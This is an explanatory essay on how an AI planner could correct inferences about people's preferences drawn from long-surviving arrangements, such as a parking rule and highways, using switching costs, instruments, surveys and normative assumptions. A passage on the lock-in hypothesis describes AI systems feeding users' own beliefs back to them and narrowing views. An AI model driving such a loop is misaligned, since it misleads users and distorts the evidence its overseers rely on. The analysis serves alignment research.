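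The philosopher Uma Narayan described women in a religious community in Old Delhi who wore the veil. They disliked some of the restrictions it placed on them but valued the standing it gave them, and they knew refusing to wear it would have serious consequences. Narayan saw them as making a reasonable bargain under pressure. An outsider who decided they had absorbed their oppressors' values would have missed how much thought they had given the decision.

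Nearly everyone's wants adapt to some extent. People learn to like the food they grew up with and stop wanting careers for which they have no talent, and it would be absurd to disregard all of these preferences. Nussbaum therefore decides which adaptations are a problem by using a list of things every person should be able to have, such as bodily health and control over their surroundings. With this list, she can criticise the widows' answers without rejecting everyone's, but an AI that used it would no longer be learning only from what people want.

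Eliasson ends with a similar worry about Stockholm. If residents come to like a policy they once opposed, politicians may feel entitled to impose other unpopular policies and wait for opinion to follow. An AI that reasoned the same way could justify almost anything people would eventually get used to.

Preferences that people formed by getting used to the first highway still count when the planner decides whether to keep it. They are a poor guide to planning a new district, because its future residents haven't yet got used to anything there.

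## How can the inference be corrected?

Suppose for thirty years a city has required builders to provide a parking space with every new home. The council reviews the rule every year and has always kept it. The city now asks an AI whether residents prefer this rule to letting builders decide how many spaces to provide. The AI can correct the inference from the rule's survival to residents' preferences in several ways, but most need evidence from outside the zoning code.

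### What would change have cost?

The most direct correction is for the AI to list what the council could legally have done at each review, including dropping the rule, and estimate how hard each option would have been. The difficulties of dropping the rule include the staff time to rewrite the code and the quarrel with neighbours who fear losing their kerbside spaces. The AI then works out which preferences would make the council's decisions likely, given the difficulties of each option. It needs old minutes, budgets and legal advice to do this, because an option that looks obvious today may have been illegal twenty years ago.

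Economists face a similar problem when they study shoppers. *Dynamic Consumer Demand at Large Scale* (2026) warns that habit looks like indifference to price in models that leave it out. It adds that many customers stay with their health insurance or electricity contracts despite sizable gains from switching. To separate taste from habit, economists follow the same households through many purchases. *Identification of Average Marginal Effects in Fixed Effects Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2021) uses this approach to measure how much earlier purchases explain brand loyalty. If a household tries a new coffee because of a discount and keeps buying it at full price, its loyalty to the old one was probably partly habit.

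A council that has never dropped its rule leaves no such record, so the AI has to learn the switching cost from another source.

The list of options can be wrong too. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she hasn't noticed the cheaper ones beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packets and high prices. In the paper's simulations, a robot tended to become too confident when its list left out some of the person's real options, and not confident enough when the list added options the person didn't have. Most of these mistakes didn't change what the robot did. By far the worst results came when the list had both faults and the best option was one the person didn't have.

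### Choices that cost little to change

The AI can rely less on its estimate of the switching cost if it gives most weight to choices people made when change was easy. In the lock-in example, a decision to keep an arrangement multiplied the odds that people liked it by 2.7 when the switching cost was 0, but by only 1.016 when it was 5. One decision made at a switching cost of 0 therefore provides about as much evidence as 64 made at a switching cost of 5.

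New arrivals often have a free choice when everyone else has a costly one. Suppose that 90 per cent of an electricity company's existing customers stay on plan A each year, but only 30 per cent of new customers choose it. On the log-odds scale,

new customers: d = ln(0.3 / 0.7) = −0.85

existing customers: d + c = ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20

The switching cost c is then about 3.05, and most customers would not choose plan A if they were starting again. This assumes that both groups have the same tastes. If the customers who most disliked plan A have already left, those who remain like it more than new customers do, and the estimate of c is too high.

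For the parking rule, the AI could look at what new towns put in their first zoning codes, or what owners do when a garage wears out. The strike on the London Underground and the fires in Boston and San Francisco gave commuters and landowners similar chances to choose afresh. But such chances are rare, and people may have to decide in a hurry. A new town may also copy its neighbour's code because that is cheaper than writing one.

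People can also make an easy choice that they would reject on reflection. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* describes someone who eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model that allows for temptation still gives a 59 per cent chance that this person prefers the café.

### Towns with similar wants and different histories

If the city never had an easy opportunity to change, the AI can compare it with places whose residents probably wanted the same things but whose histories differ. When an outside event made the histories differ, as in a natural experiment, that event can serve as what statisticians call an instrument. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) gives the three standard conditions for an instrument. For a city, these mean that the event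 must have changed the earlier arrangement, must be unrelated to hidden influences such as what residents wanted or who held power, and must affect today's arrangement only through the earlier one.

Suppose that thirty years ago a state agency sent every town a model zoning code, and a random subset of towns got a version with a parking rule. Of those towns, 80 per cent adopted the rule, compared with 30 per cent of the others. Today, 70 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second have the rule.

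effect of early adoption = (70 − 40) / (80 − 30) = 0.6

Among towns that adopted the rule because of the mailing, early adoption raised the chance of having it today by 60 percentage points. An AI should therefore attribute the rule in those towns largely to the mailing. But this estimate doesn't show whether the rule survived because it was hard to repeal or because residents had come to want parking.

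The calculation needs many comparable towns and a good record of the event, and it fails if any of the conditions fails. If few towns read the mailing, it hardly changed anything. If the agency sent the parking version to mayors who had asked for it, the mailing was related to what those towns already wanted. If that version also required wide roads, residents may have come to support parking because of the roads rather than the earlier rule.

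Researchers who train AI systems to imitate experts have begun to use instruments as well. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a driver who reacts when the car in front brakes. The braking also changes the distance between the cars, but the recordings leave out the braking, and a system that applies ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to them earns only half the driver's reward. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) identifies the patterns of cause and effect that still let a system imitate an expert when something is hidden, and later research extended this to inverse reinforcement learning.

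Shao and colleagues consider an airline whose staff know about seasons and events that are missing from the data. Operating costs also move prices in ways the staff don't foresee, so a system that copied the recorded prices would mistake these movements for part of the staff's policy. The researchers use older records as the instrument. A record from before the latest cost change still helps predict the present situation, but the cost change can't have affected it. In a simulation, their method came closest to the experts, while plain copying did about as badly as choosing at random. The advantage shrank as the disturbances lasted longer, because the system then had to rely on older, less informative records.

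The method requires an estimate of how long a hidden disturbance lasts. In *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025) found that earlier methods did much worse when a disturbance affected three consecutive actions instead of two. They proposed a statistical test for finding a record old enough to serve as an instrument. But they proved that the test can't distinguish good instruments from bad ones when all the relationships are linear and the random variation follows a bell curve.

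If the same landowning families have had hidden influence over a city council for sixty years, every record from those years may reflect it, so the city's own past can't serve as an instrument. These imitation methods also aim to reproduce what an expert would do, and a perfect imitation of the council would keep the parking rule.

### A range for influence

Comparing towns doesn't show how much say each group had within a town. The AI can repeat the inference with a range of plausible weights for each group's influence, rather than guessing a single weight, and report which conclusions hold across the whole range.

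In the earlier example, a council built a road that left each of ninety residents 1 unit worse off. The AI could infer only that each of the ten people who wanted the road gained at least 9/w units, where w was their influence weight. Suppose the AI now has to judge a second road and a footbridge, either of which would benefit the ten as much as the first road did. The second road would leave each of the ninety 0.8 units worse off, and the footbridge would leave them 0.2 units worse off.

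| Influence weight of each of the ten (w) | Smallest gain to each of the ten | Smallest total from the road | Smallest total from the footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | +18 | +72 |
| 2 | 4.5 | −27 | +27 |
| 3 | 3 | −42 | +12 |

If the AI is confident that w is between 1 and 3, it can recommend the footbridge, but it can be sure that the road is worth building only if w is below 1.25. This threshold may be the most useful thing to report, since residents can judge whether the ten had 25 per cent more influence than everyone else. Benac and colleagues point out that statisticians have long used such tests to check whether an omitted factor could overturn a result. Their method can also identify the situations in which missing information matters most.

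The AI has to base the range on evidence, such as comparisons of council votes with referendums. If the range is too narrow, the AI has assumed the answer, but it can conclude little from a range that is too wide. A single weight for each group may also be wrong, because a group can have a lot of influence over roads and none over schools, as Dahl found in New Haven.

### Who objected and who left

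Records of how the city made its decisions can narrow the range. The AI can check whom officials consulted, who resisted, what changed as a result and who moved away afterwards. If the planning board moved a garage entrance after one letter from a hotel but ignored a petition from 400 tenants, the hotel probably had more influence.

Such records can also reveal mistakes in the AI's list of options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* notes that if a person chooses something the robot's list ruled out, the list must be wrong, and the robot should fall back on a safe policy. If builders once sued for permission to build homes without parking, the AI can learn from the record that somebody wanted that option and that the city refused it.

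Changes of address matter because a survey of today's residents leaves out everyone who has moved away. Suppose a district of 1,000 people was evenly divided over the parking rule, and garages then raised rents. If 40 per cent of the rule's opponents and 10 per cent of its supporters moved away, 300 opponents and 450 supporters would remain. The rule would then have 60 per cent support, although nobody had changed their mind. An AI could correctly conclude that most current residents support the rule, but it would be wrong to infer that most residents did when the city adopted it. Staying doesn't prove approval either. Many Black families stayed beside the interstates because they were shut out of other neighbourhoods.

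Officials wrote many of these records, and people who expected to lose may have left none. A petition also shows that tenants objected, but not how much they would have given up to get their way.

### Asking about real alternatives

To learn how strongly people want something, the AI can ask them to choose between specific alternatives with stated costs. For example, it can ask whether they would rather rent a flat with a parking space for $1,450 a month or the same flat without one for $1,300. The alternatives should include ones the current rule forbids, and the people asked should include those who would like to live in the city but can't afford to.

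Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, developed a method for learning a society's values from such choices. They used a Swiss survey in which 388 people each made nine choices between two train routes. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and time between trains. The researchers assumed that the values that mattered were speed, low cost and comfort. Their program learned how well each route served each value and sorted people into groups that weighed the values differently.

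With a single set of weights, the program matched 80.7 per cent of people's choices, and with three groups it matched 84.5 per cent. About 262 people cared almost entirely about comfort, 88 mainly about speed and 38 mainly about cost. Business travellers were more than twice as common in the speed group as in the whole sample, although the program had no data on why people were travelling. The single set of weights counted only comfort, which would have misrepresented about a third of the sample.

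The researchers' definitions may have affected this result. They counted a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and more frequent trains. In the 28 per cent of cases where one route was better on only one of these, they let the program decide which was more comfortable. They suspect that this increased the number of choices the program explained by comfort. The survey also offered only train routes, so the researchers couldn't identify people who would rather have driven.

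A year later, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to sequences of decisions. Its program has people compare courses of action throughout its training. In a simulated fire rescue, it matched 96.8 per cent of preferences. A version that learned from a fixed set of comparisons matched 91.5 per cent but acted incompetently, because what it had learned didn't carry over to the situations its own actions created. This is a reason for an AI city planner to ask residents about the plan it is about to propose instead of reusing an old poll. However, the simulated people had fixed values, while real residents' values may change.

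Who answers which question also matters. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, examine systems that learn from people's ratings of a chatbot's answers to their own questions. Medical experts ask more specialised questions and prefer more technical answers, so the system may wrongly conclude that anyone with a specialised question wants jargon. A city that learns from complaints has a similar problem, because the people who write in about parking are mostly drivers. Assigning questions to residents at random avoids this, as long as every kind of resident is asked about every alternative.

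Even then, the way the AI combines the answers can change the result. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar cite research showing that averaging over groups the system can't distinguish amounts to a Borda count, in which an option scores a point each time someone prefers it to a rival. Suppose 60 residents rank having no parking rule first, a one-space rule second and a two-space rule last. Another 40 rank one space first, two spaces second and no rule last. The one-space rule wins with 140 points, against 120 for no rule and 40 for the two-space rule. Without the two-space option, which is nobody's first choice, having no rule would win by 60 to 40.

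### How likely is it that people prefer the parking rule?

The AI can now combine its evidence on the parking rule. It starts with even odds that residents prefer the rule. If the switching cost is 5, the rule's thirty years of survival multiply those odds by only 1.6. Then a survey finds a majority against the rule. Suppose the probability of this result is 0.8 if residents really prefer to let builders decide, and 0.2 if they prefer the rule. The result is then four times as likely if they don't prefer the rule.

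odds = 1 × 1.6 / 4 = 0.4

probability = 0.4 / 1.4 = 29%

The answer depends on the switching cost and the survey's reliability, meaning the chance that it identifies the option people prefer. Each figure below is the chance that residents prefer the rule.

| Switching cost | Ratio from thirty years of survival | No survey | Survey 60% reliable | Survey 80% reliable | Survey 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
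| 3 | 26 | 96% | 95% | 87% | 74% |
| 4 | 3.5 | 78% | 70% | 47% | 28% |
| 5 | 1.6 | 62% | 52% | 29% | 15% |
| 6 | 1.2 | 54% | 44% | 23% | 12% |

If the AI had ignored the switching cost, the odds of ten trillion to one would have outweighed any of these surveys. With the 80 per cent survey, an AI that can't tell whether the cost is 3 or 5 should report a chance of between 29 and 87 per cent, a range too wide to settle the question.

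Most of that uncertainty comes from assuming thirty separate reviews. If the council seriously considered the rule only three times and approved it without discussion in the other years, the ratio is 1.4 at a cost of 3 and 1.05 at a cost of 5. With the same survey, the chance that residents prefer the rule is 26 per cent at the lower cost and 21 per cent at the higher. So the AI might learn more from reading the council minutes than from a better survey.

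Because people tend to favour what they already have, a majority against the rule is stronger evidence than it looks. Suppose this tendency lowers the chance of such a majority to 0.6 if residents prefer the alternative, and to 0.1 if they prefer the rule. The ratio against the rule then rises from 4 to 6 (0.6/0.1), and the 29 per cent falls to 21. A majority for the rule would have given a ratio of only 2.25 (0.9/0.4) in its favour.

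With a switching cost of 5, the city may still be right to keep the rule where it already applies, but in a new district the AI should recommend letting builders decide.

### Learning what not to break

An AI that is still unsure can treat an existing arrangement as a reason to be careful about removing it, but not as a reason to build more of the same. Before it recommends demolishing a garage, for example, it would find out what else the demolition would destroy and ask the people affected. It might learn that a half-empty garage hosts a popular market on Saturdays. To decide what to build next, it would rely on surveys and on choices people made when change was easy.

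This correction needs less data than the others because it requires only information about what exists and how that would change without human effort. Asking people before demolishing a market hall takes a few weeks, but nobody can undo the demolition.

The AI still has to decide what counts as breaking something. Shah gives the example of a system that notices most cliffs have no warning signs and so stops people from putting signs up. To avoid this, the AI should protect things that people made or looked after, rather than every existing pattern.

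Caution also harms people. Families who live beside an elevated highway breathe its fumes for as long as the city delays a decision, and the people it displaced have nothing left there to protect.

### When an AI learns from its own effects

All these corrections become harder to apply once the AI's advice starts to change the evidence. Suppose it advises ten new towns to adopt the parking rule because the rule has survived elsewhere, and they do. If it later counts each town as new evidence with a ratio of 1.6, the odds that people prefer the rule rise from 1.6 to about 176 to 1, even though the adoptions show only that towns follow its advice. The new garages also make the rule harder to abandon and residents more used to driving, so later surveys may favour the rule as well.

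Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, study a similar loop in language models, which learn opinions from people and repeat them to other people. In their mathematical model, each person gathers evidence about a question and also consults an AI that learns from everyone's current beliefs. People treat the AI's answer as independent, although it partly repeats what they told it, and so they count their own evidence twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence. The group becomes locked in to a false belief if

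(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

where N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each person and λ₂ is how much each person trusts the AI. A value of 1 means taking the other's belief as seriously as one's own. With a hundred people, it is enough for both kinds of trust to be slightly above 0.1. Below the threshold, the group eventually finds the truth. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each voice less weight in a larger group, so a large number of users doesn't guarantee lock-in.

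They also ran simulations in which a small language model played a hundred people with differing views on a contested topic. These people repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had read all their opinions. On each of four topics, the simulated people's views converged near one extreme. This is weak evidence about real people, because the same language model played both the people and the authority.

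Qiu and colleagues looked for real-world evidence by measuring the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in a year of ChatGPT messages from 167,062 users. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5 Turbo. On their main measure, the trend turned downward after all three model updates they could study. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and can't yet explain the drops. People who write about fewer subjects don't necessarily agree more about them, so the study is better evidence that the loop is possible than that it has already narrowed people's values.

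Qiu and colleagues point out that current alignment methods treat human feedback as something the AI can't influence. An AI can weaken the loop by recording its own recommendations and leaving the places that followed them out of its evidence. It would then give each of the ten towns that took its advice a ratio of 1, and its odds would stay at 1.6. It can also keep data from before it gave any advice, or choose some districts at random in which it gives none. These precautions become less effective as its influence spreads, because neighbouring towns may copy the ten, and planners in the districts where it gave no advice may consult the same AI on their own.

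## Can a correction avoid assuming what people want?

Before an AI can remove the effects of switching costs and unequal influence from what it has learned, it needs some idea of what people would want without them. To call the highway's route a distortion, for example, the AI has to believe that the tenants along it wanted to be left alone, and that their wants should have counted for more than they did. It can't get either belief from the map or from watching the city for longer, for a reason that researchers first worked out in the case of a single person.

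### Any wants can fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an AI that can already predict everything a person will do. They describe the person with a reward function R and a "planner" p, which includes all the person's skills, habits and mistakes, and turns the reward function into behaviour:

p(R) = π

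The AI knows the behaviour, π (pi), and has to work out the planner, p, and the reward function, R. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, because one possible planner produces π whatever reward function it receives. Even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function. The AI can't find a safe way to act without knowing more, because whatever it does, its loss would be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the evidence.

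Scientists usually prefer the simplest of rival explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Three absurd explanations are among the simplest by this measure, because a program can build each one from the behaviour itself with only a few extra instructions. Their proof concerns one person, but each explanation has an equivalent for a city.

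| A person | A city that keeps its highway |
|---|---|
| Wants nothing, and would act the same way whatever they wanted | Residents don't care, and the council would keep the highway whatever they wanted |
| Wants to do exactly what they do, and always chooses the best option | Residents want exactly what exists, and the council always obliges them |
| Wants to avoid exactly what they do, and always chooses the worst option | Residents want the opposite of what exists, and the council always defies them |

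A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to describe people's mistakes in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers can change how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that realistic explanations are longer, but don't prove it. They do prove that, in any reasonable programming language, each explanation has a counterpart of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite and is correspondingly bad at getting it.

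The post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with two physical theories that make identical predictions, so no measurement can change how likely one is relative to the other. That hardly matters in physics, where either theory can be used to make predictions. But an AI that acted on the opposite of what people want would do them great harm.

### From mistakes to influence

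The same argument applies to a city if the council takes the place of the planner. The council turns residents' wants into decisions and gives some people more influence than others. For any list of wants, some possible council would have made the decisions the AI observes.

In the district of a hundred people, the AI could work out the ten residents' gain multiplied by their influence because it assumed that the council gave everyone some positive weight. If the council might also have ignored some groups or worked against them, the AI can't infer even that much. An AI that followed Occam's razor would also tend to treat existing arrangements as what most people wanted, because "everyone had equal influence" is a shorter explanation than a list of each group's influence.

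Armstrong and Mindermann also consider people whose choices someone else has taken over. Suppose a tenant speaks against the highway until her landlord threatens to evict her, and then speaks in favour of it. Everything she says fits both the explanation that she sincerely wants the highway whenever somebody threatens her and the explanation that she still opposes it but is afraid to say so.

One definition of overriding someone is putting them in a situation where their behaviour serves their own reward function badly. Under this definition, an AI has to decide what a tenant wants before it can judge whether her landlord overrode her. The definition also lacks a natural baseline, because an AI that only failed to make her perfectly rational would count as overriding her.

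### Which assumptions restore an answer?

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs some beliefs it can't get from observation alone, about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these beliefs "normative assumptions". They point out that people often agree about what somebody else wants, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

Practical corrections also rely on assumptions about what people want. Comparing two towns assumes that similar people want similar things. Using a survey assumes that people's answers reflect what they want better than their habits do. Both assumptions are reasonable, but someone who rejected them could explain the same data differently.

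Evidence about how people reached a decision can narrow down what they might want. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong hand at poker and decides to call Bob's bet. She may want his money and have calculated that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has a better hand. She calls in either case, but if the AI could see that she considered only the cards, it could infer that she wants the money.

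A highway department's memos can serve a similar purpose. If the engineers compared only land prices, the AI can infer that they didn't weigh the tenants' wants. But it still has to interpret the words, for example by working out whether an official who wrote "blight" meant damaged buildings or poor residents.

A different assumption is that people's wants fit together. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that people want many things because they expect those things to help with something more basic. Miriam wants a flu vaccination because she doesn't want flu. The value of an outcome o is then

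V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

where r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake, and the sum runs over the other outcomes x that o affects. In the simplest case, the impact on x is the change in its probability multiplied by how much better or worse the person's life is with x than without it.

Suppose a tenant would lose 100 units if her child had an asthma attack, and a highway would raise the yearly chance of one from 10 to 25 per cent. The added risk is worth −15 to her. If quicker journeys are worth 5, the highway's total value to her is −10, so the AI can infer that she would oppose the highway even if she has never mentioned it. This inference relies on her wish for a healthy child, which influential people are less likely to have changed than her opinion of a road.

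The inference assumes that the tenant knows about the fumes. If she believes they are harmless, the highway is worth +5 to her. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should act on what people want or on what they would want if their beliefs were accurate. The AI also has to estimate the figures of 100 and 5, and it may underestimate how much she cares about health if it relies on her past choices and she could never afford to live away from traffic.

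### The case for keeping what exists

Conservative thinkers offer another normative assumption, that long-lasting arrangements deserve some trust. Edmund Burke argued in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) that each person's stock of reason is small, and that people do better to draw on what nations have accumulated over centuries. The economist Friedrich Hayek added that useful knowledge is scattered among so many people that no planner could collect it. He thought many rules survive because the groups that followed them prospered, even if nobody in those groups could explain why the rules worked.

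These arguments are strongest for practices that many people have tried and could have dropped, such as a town's market day. They are much weaker for a highway that officials designed centrally and built once, mostly with federal money. Hayek distrusted that kind of planning, so a highway's survival doesn't give it the sort of authority he had in mind.

In *The Thing* (1929), G. K. Chesterton argued that a reformer who sees no use for a fence across a road should leave it up until he knows why it was put there. An AI can follow this advice only if it studies an arrangement's history as well as its present form. Suppose it learns that officials chose a highway's route because the land was cheap and the tenants couldn't stop them. It has then met Chesterton's condition and can recommend removing the highway, unless the highway has since acquired another use that matters more.

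In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) bases his bias towards keeping valuable things both on respect for the things themselves and on their personal value to people with a special relation to them. For example, a woman who learned to read in a branch library may want to keep it even if a better one would replace it. Cohen also suggests that people should accept some things as given instead of reshaping everything to suit themselves. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the bias isn't absolute, so a large enough improvement can outweigh it.

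A planner that adds up costs and benefits can allow for much of this. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that many of Cohen's examples make sense if historical significance is valuable in itself. The planner can then include that value in the total. But Bushnell (2022), in a thesis that defends conservatism, objects that people are likely to value the same institutions differently. The library's neighbours may love it while families across town would rather have a clinic. A general respect for what exists doesn't settle whose attachment should prevail.

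### Testing for status quo bias

Bostrom and Ord devised the reversal test to check whether respect for what exists has become a bias. It works for anything that can vary by degree. Suppose a district has 1,000 homes and 1,000 parking spaces, and a planner proposes cutting the parking spaces to 800. When residents object that this would make life worse, the planner asks whether 1,200 would be better.

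Residents who say yes pass the test, because they don't object to change as such. Those who think 1,200 would also be worse are claiming that the district happens to have about the right number. Bostrom and Ord consider this unlikely, because only a few possible numbers can be better than those on either side of them. They therefore expect these residents to explain why the present number is one of those few.

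One explanation is that some process has adjusted the number over time. Bostrom and Ord accept this for the size of the human heart, because natural selection favors hearts of the right size. Hayek explains rules in a similar way, but Bostrom and Ord's objections to relying on evolution apply to his account too. Conditions may have changed, the process may never have tried the better option, and it may not select for what makes people's lives go well. For example, a parking rule might last because it suits landowners.

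Transition costs are another explanation. Bostrom and Ord agree that there would be little point in making everyone four inches taller, since clothes, buildings and vehicles would no longer fit. Similarly, parking may not be worth changing in either direction. To allow for such costs they propose a double reversal test, which would work as follows in the district:

1. A factory closes, and residents start using its car park. The district now has 1,200 spaces.
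2. To return to 1,000, the city replaces 200 kerbside spaces with trees, and residents approve.
3. Years later a new firm takes back the car park, which leaves 800 spaces.
4. The planner asks whether the city should now remove the trees to get back to 1,000.

If residents say no, they are accepting the 800 spaces they originally rejected. Bostrom and Ord would take this as a strong reason to think planting the trees would have been a good idea even if the factory had never closed. Residents have to get used to 800 spaces either way, so their answer already takes that adjustment into account.

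The test doesn't properly allow for the cost of construction, however. Suppose planting the trees costs $2 million and removing them costs another $2 million. Let b be how much better off residents are with 800 spaces than with 1,000, in millions of dollars, not counting construction. Residents will leave the trees in place if b is above −2, but planting them was worthwhile only if b is above 2. If b is −1, residents would rather have the parking but still refuse to pay for its return. The test would recommend a project that makes them worse off.

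This gap hardly matters in Bostrom and Ord's own example because it involves a cheap medical treatment. For a highway that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to build or remove, the gap is so wide that residents' answers would show very little. The test is much more useful for a rule about buildings that don't exist yet, because changing a number in a draft code costs almost nothing.

Even then, the test examines people's judgments but doesn't determine whose to use. Drivers in the district may want the parking back, while people without cars may want to keep the trees.

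### Are equal weights neutral?

Giving everyone the same weight is itself a judgment about values. Suppose a new road would give each of ninety residents 1 unit of benefit and cause each of ten tenants 8 units of harm. The total is +10, so an AI that used equal weights would recommend the road. If it counted the tenants' losses double because they have more at stake, the total would be −70. If the tenants had to consent, the others would have to compensate them before the road could go ahead. And if the tenants had a right to stay in their homes, a positive total wouldn't be enough to justify moving them.

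Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain the usual argument for adding up what people want, which comes from the economist John Harsanyi. It assumes that everyone has consistent preferences about uncertain outcomes and the same beliefs about what will happen, that the AI's preferences are consistent too, and that the AI prefers whatever everyone else prefers. Its score for an outcome must then be a weighted sum of people's own scores:

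U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued for equal weights by imagining someone who had an equal chance of being any of the people affected and didn't mind risk. The road offers such a person an average gain of 0.1. A more cautious person might turn it down because of the one-in-ten chance of losing 8. The AI can't learn from the residents' behaviour how cautious to be on other people's behalf, so equal weights are a moral choice. They are a reasonable default and are easier to defend than weights inferred from the tax code, which may only reflect the influence each group already had.

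Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe cases where other weights might be better. They suggest that copyright holders might have a veto over an AI that wrote stories by copying protected work, even if most people would enjoy it. To judge harmful content, a developer might choose the people it harms most, partly because they tend to know more about the harm. In a serious disagreement, the developer might even give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly.

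A tenant beside a highway ramp knows more about its noise than a commuter who drives past. But homeowners who want to block an apartment building could ask for a veto on the same grounds, so someone still has to decide which stakes deserve special weight.

### A standard for the planner's job

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather align an AI with the standards that suit its role than with anyone's preferences. A good assistant, for example, admits when it is unsure what a person wants, helps with a hard choice without pretending to know which option is best, and respects other people's interests. The researchers want everyone with a stake in the AI to negotiate and agree on these standards.

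For a city planner, such a standard might require the AI to list every household that a route would displace and give at least one alternative that displaces none. The AI could do this without knowing how much anyone likes highways, so the standard depends much less on evidence from the status quo.

History can still affect the standards. The federal criteria for interstate routes were standards of this kind, and they helped send roads through poor districts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wouldn't accept those criteria, because the tenants hadn't agreed to them. But a negotiation today could favour people with more time, money and expertise, much as planning hearings do. *Position* also raises the problem that a negotiation among people with harmful values may end up endorsing those values.

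### Asking people for their reasons

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) objects that a ranking of preferences doesn't record why anyone holds them. Someone who puts a career before relationships may be ambitious or may be giving in to social pressure. Some researchers try to correct preferences by asking what a person would want with full information and without biases. Edelman and colleagues argue that this correction also relies on outside moral judgments, because nothing in the preferences themselves determines what counts as full information.

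One proposal is to use "thick models of value", which record what a value is about and how it relates to other values. In one method, called moral graph elicitation, a language model interviews people about a difficult case and asks what they would pay attention to when choosing. One such case is how a chatbot should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. People who began with a religious instruction often went on to talk about whether the girl could consult a mentor she trusted. Participants then judge whether someone becomes wiser by moving from one value to another, and a program combines these judgments into a graph. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

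In the highway case, an interview like this could separate ends from means. A resident who says "keep the highway" may explain that she needs to reach her mother within twenty minutes, and a good rail line might do that as well. The AI could then give her reason some weight when considering a new district, without assuming that she likes highways.

But people who have adapted to having little may also give modest reasons, and someone who has never lived near good public transport may not think to mention it. Edelman and colleagues suggest several ways to decide what counts as a norm. One is whether the relevant community practises or accepts it. This would exclude rules that nobody follows, but it could favour customs that powerful people established. Another is whether people can justify the norm to one another, which gives the tenants more room to challenge such customs. Edelman and colleagues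 acknowledge that most of this work is still theoretical.

### A floor beneath preferences

*Position* relies more on what people aspire to than on what they choose. It proposes that AI systems aim to be competent while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful, and adapt to different preferences only after meeting this minimum standard.

*Position* bases its argument on a joint equilibrium between values and institutions, in which each helps sustain the other. In Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt, about nine in ten people say that getting a job through personal connections is common. Using connections is a sensible response to offices that don't treat strangers fairly, and *Position* calls such habits rational adaptations, not defects of character. But they also help keep those offices unfair. An AI that learned from these habits would help applicants find the right contact and so strengthen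 a system that many of them would like to escape.

Each part of the floor has an outside check. Facts can show whether an answer is accurate, and results can show whether advice was competent. An auditor can compare what the AI asserts with what it internally represents as true. Lawfulness depends on whether officials apply rules predictably and to everyone. Critics may say that these standards reflect one culture. *Position* grants that choosing them belongs to a tradition, but replies that the standards themselves don't depend on what a population prefers, which gives them some protection against habit and influence.

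That protection is limited, because someone still chooses the laws and the goals. A city could apply a ban on apartments predictably and to every owner and still exclude people who couldn't afford a house. *Position* accepts that statutes can be unjust. It also judges competence by the user's goal, so an AI working for a highway department could competently find the cheapest route through the poorest district without breaking a law or lying.

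*Position* places disagreements about goals, such as growth against conservation, within a range of legitimate trade-offs above the floor. The choice between a highway and a boulevard usually falls within that range. An AI could therefore stay above the floor and still need to find out what residents want and decide whose losses count most.
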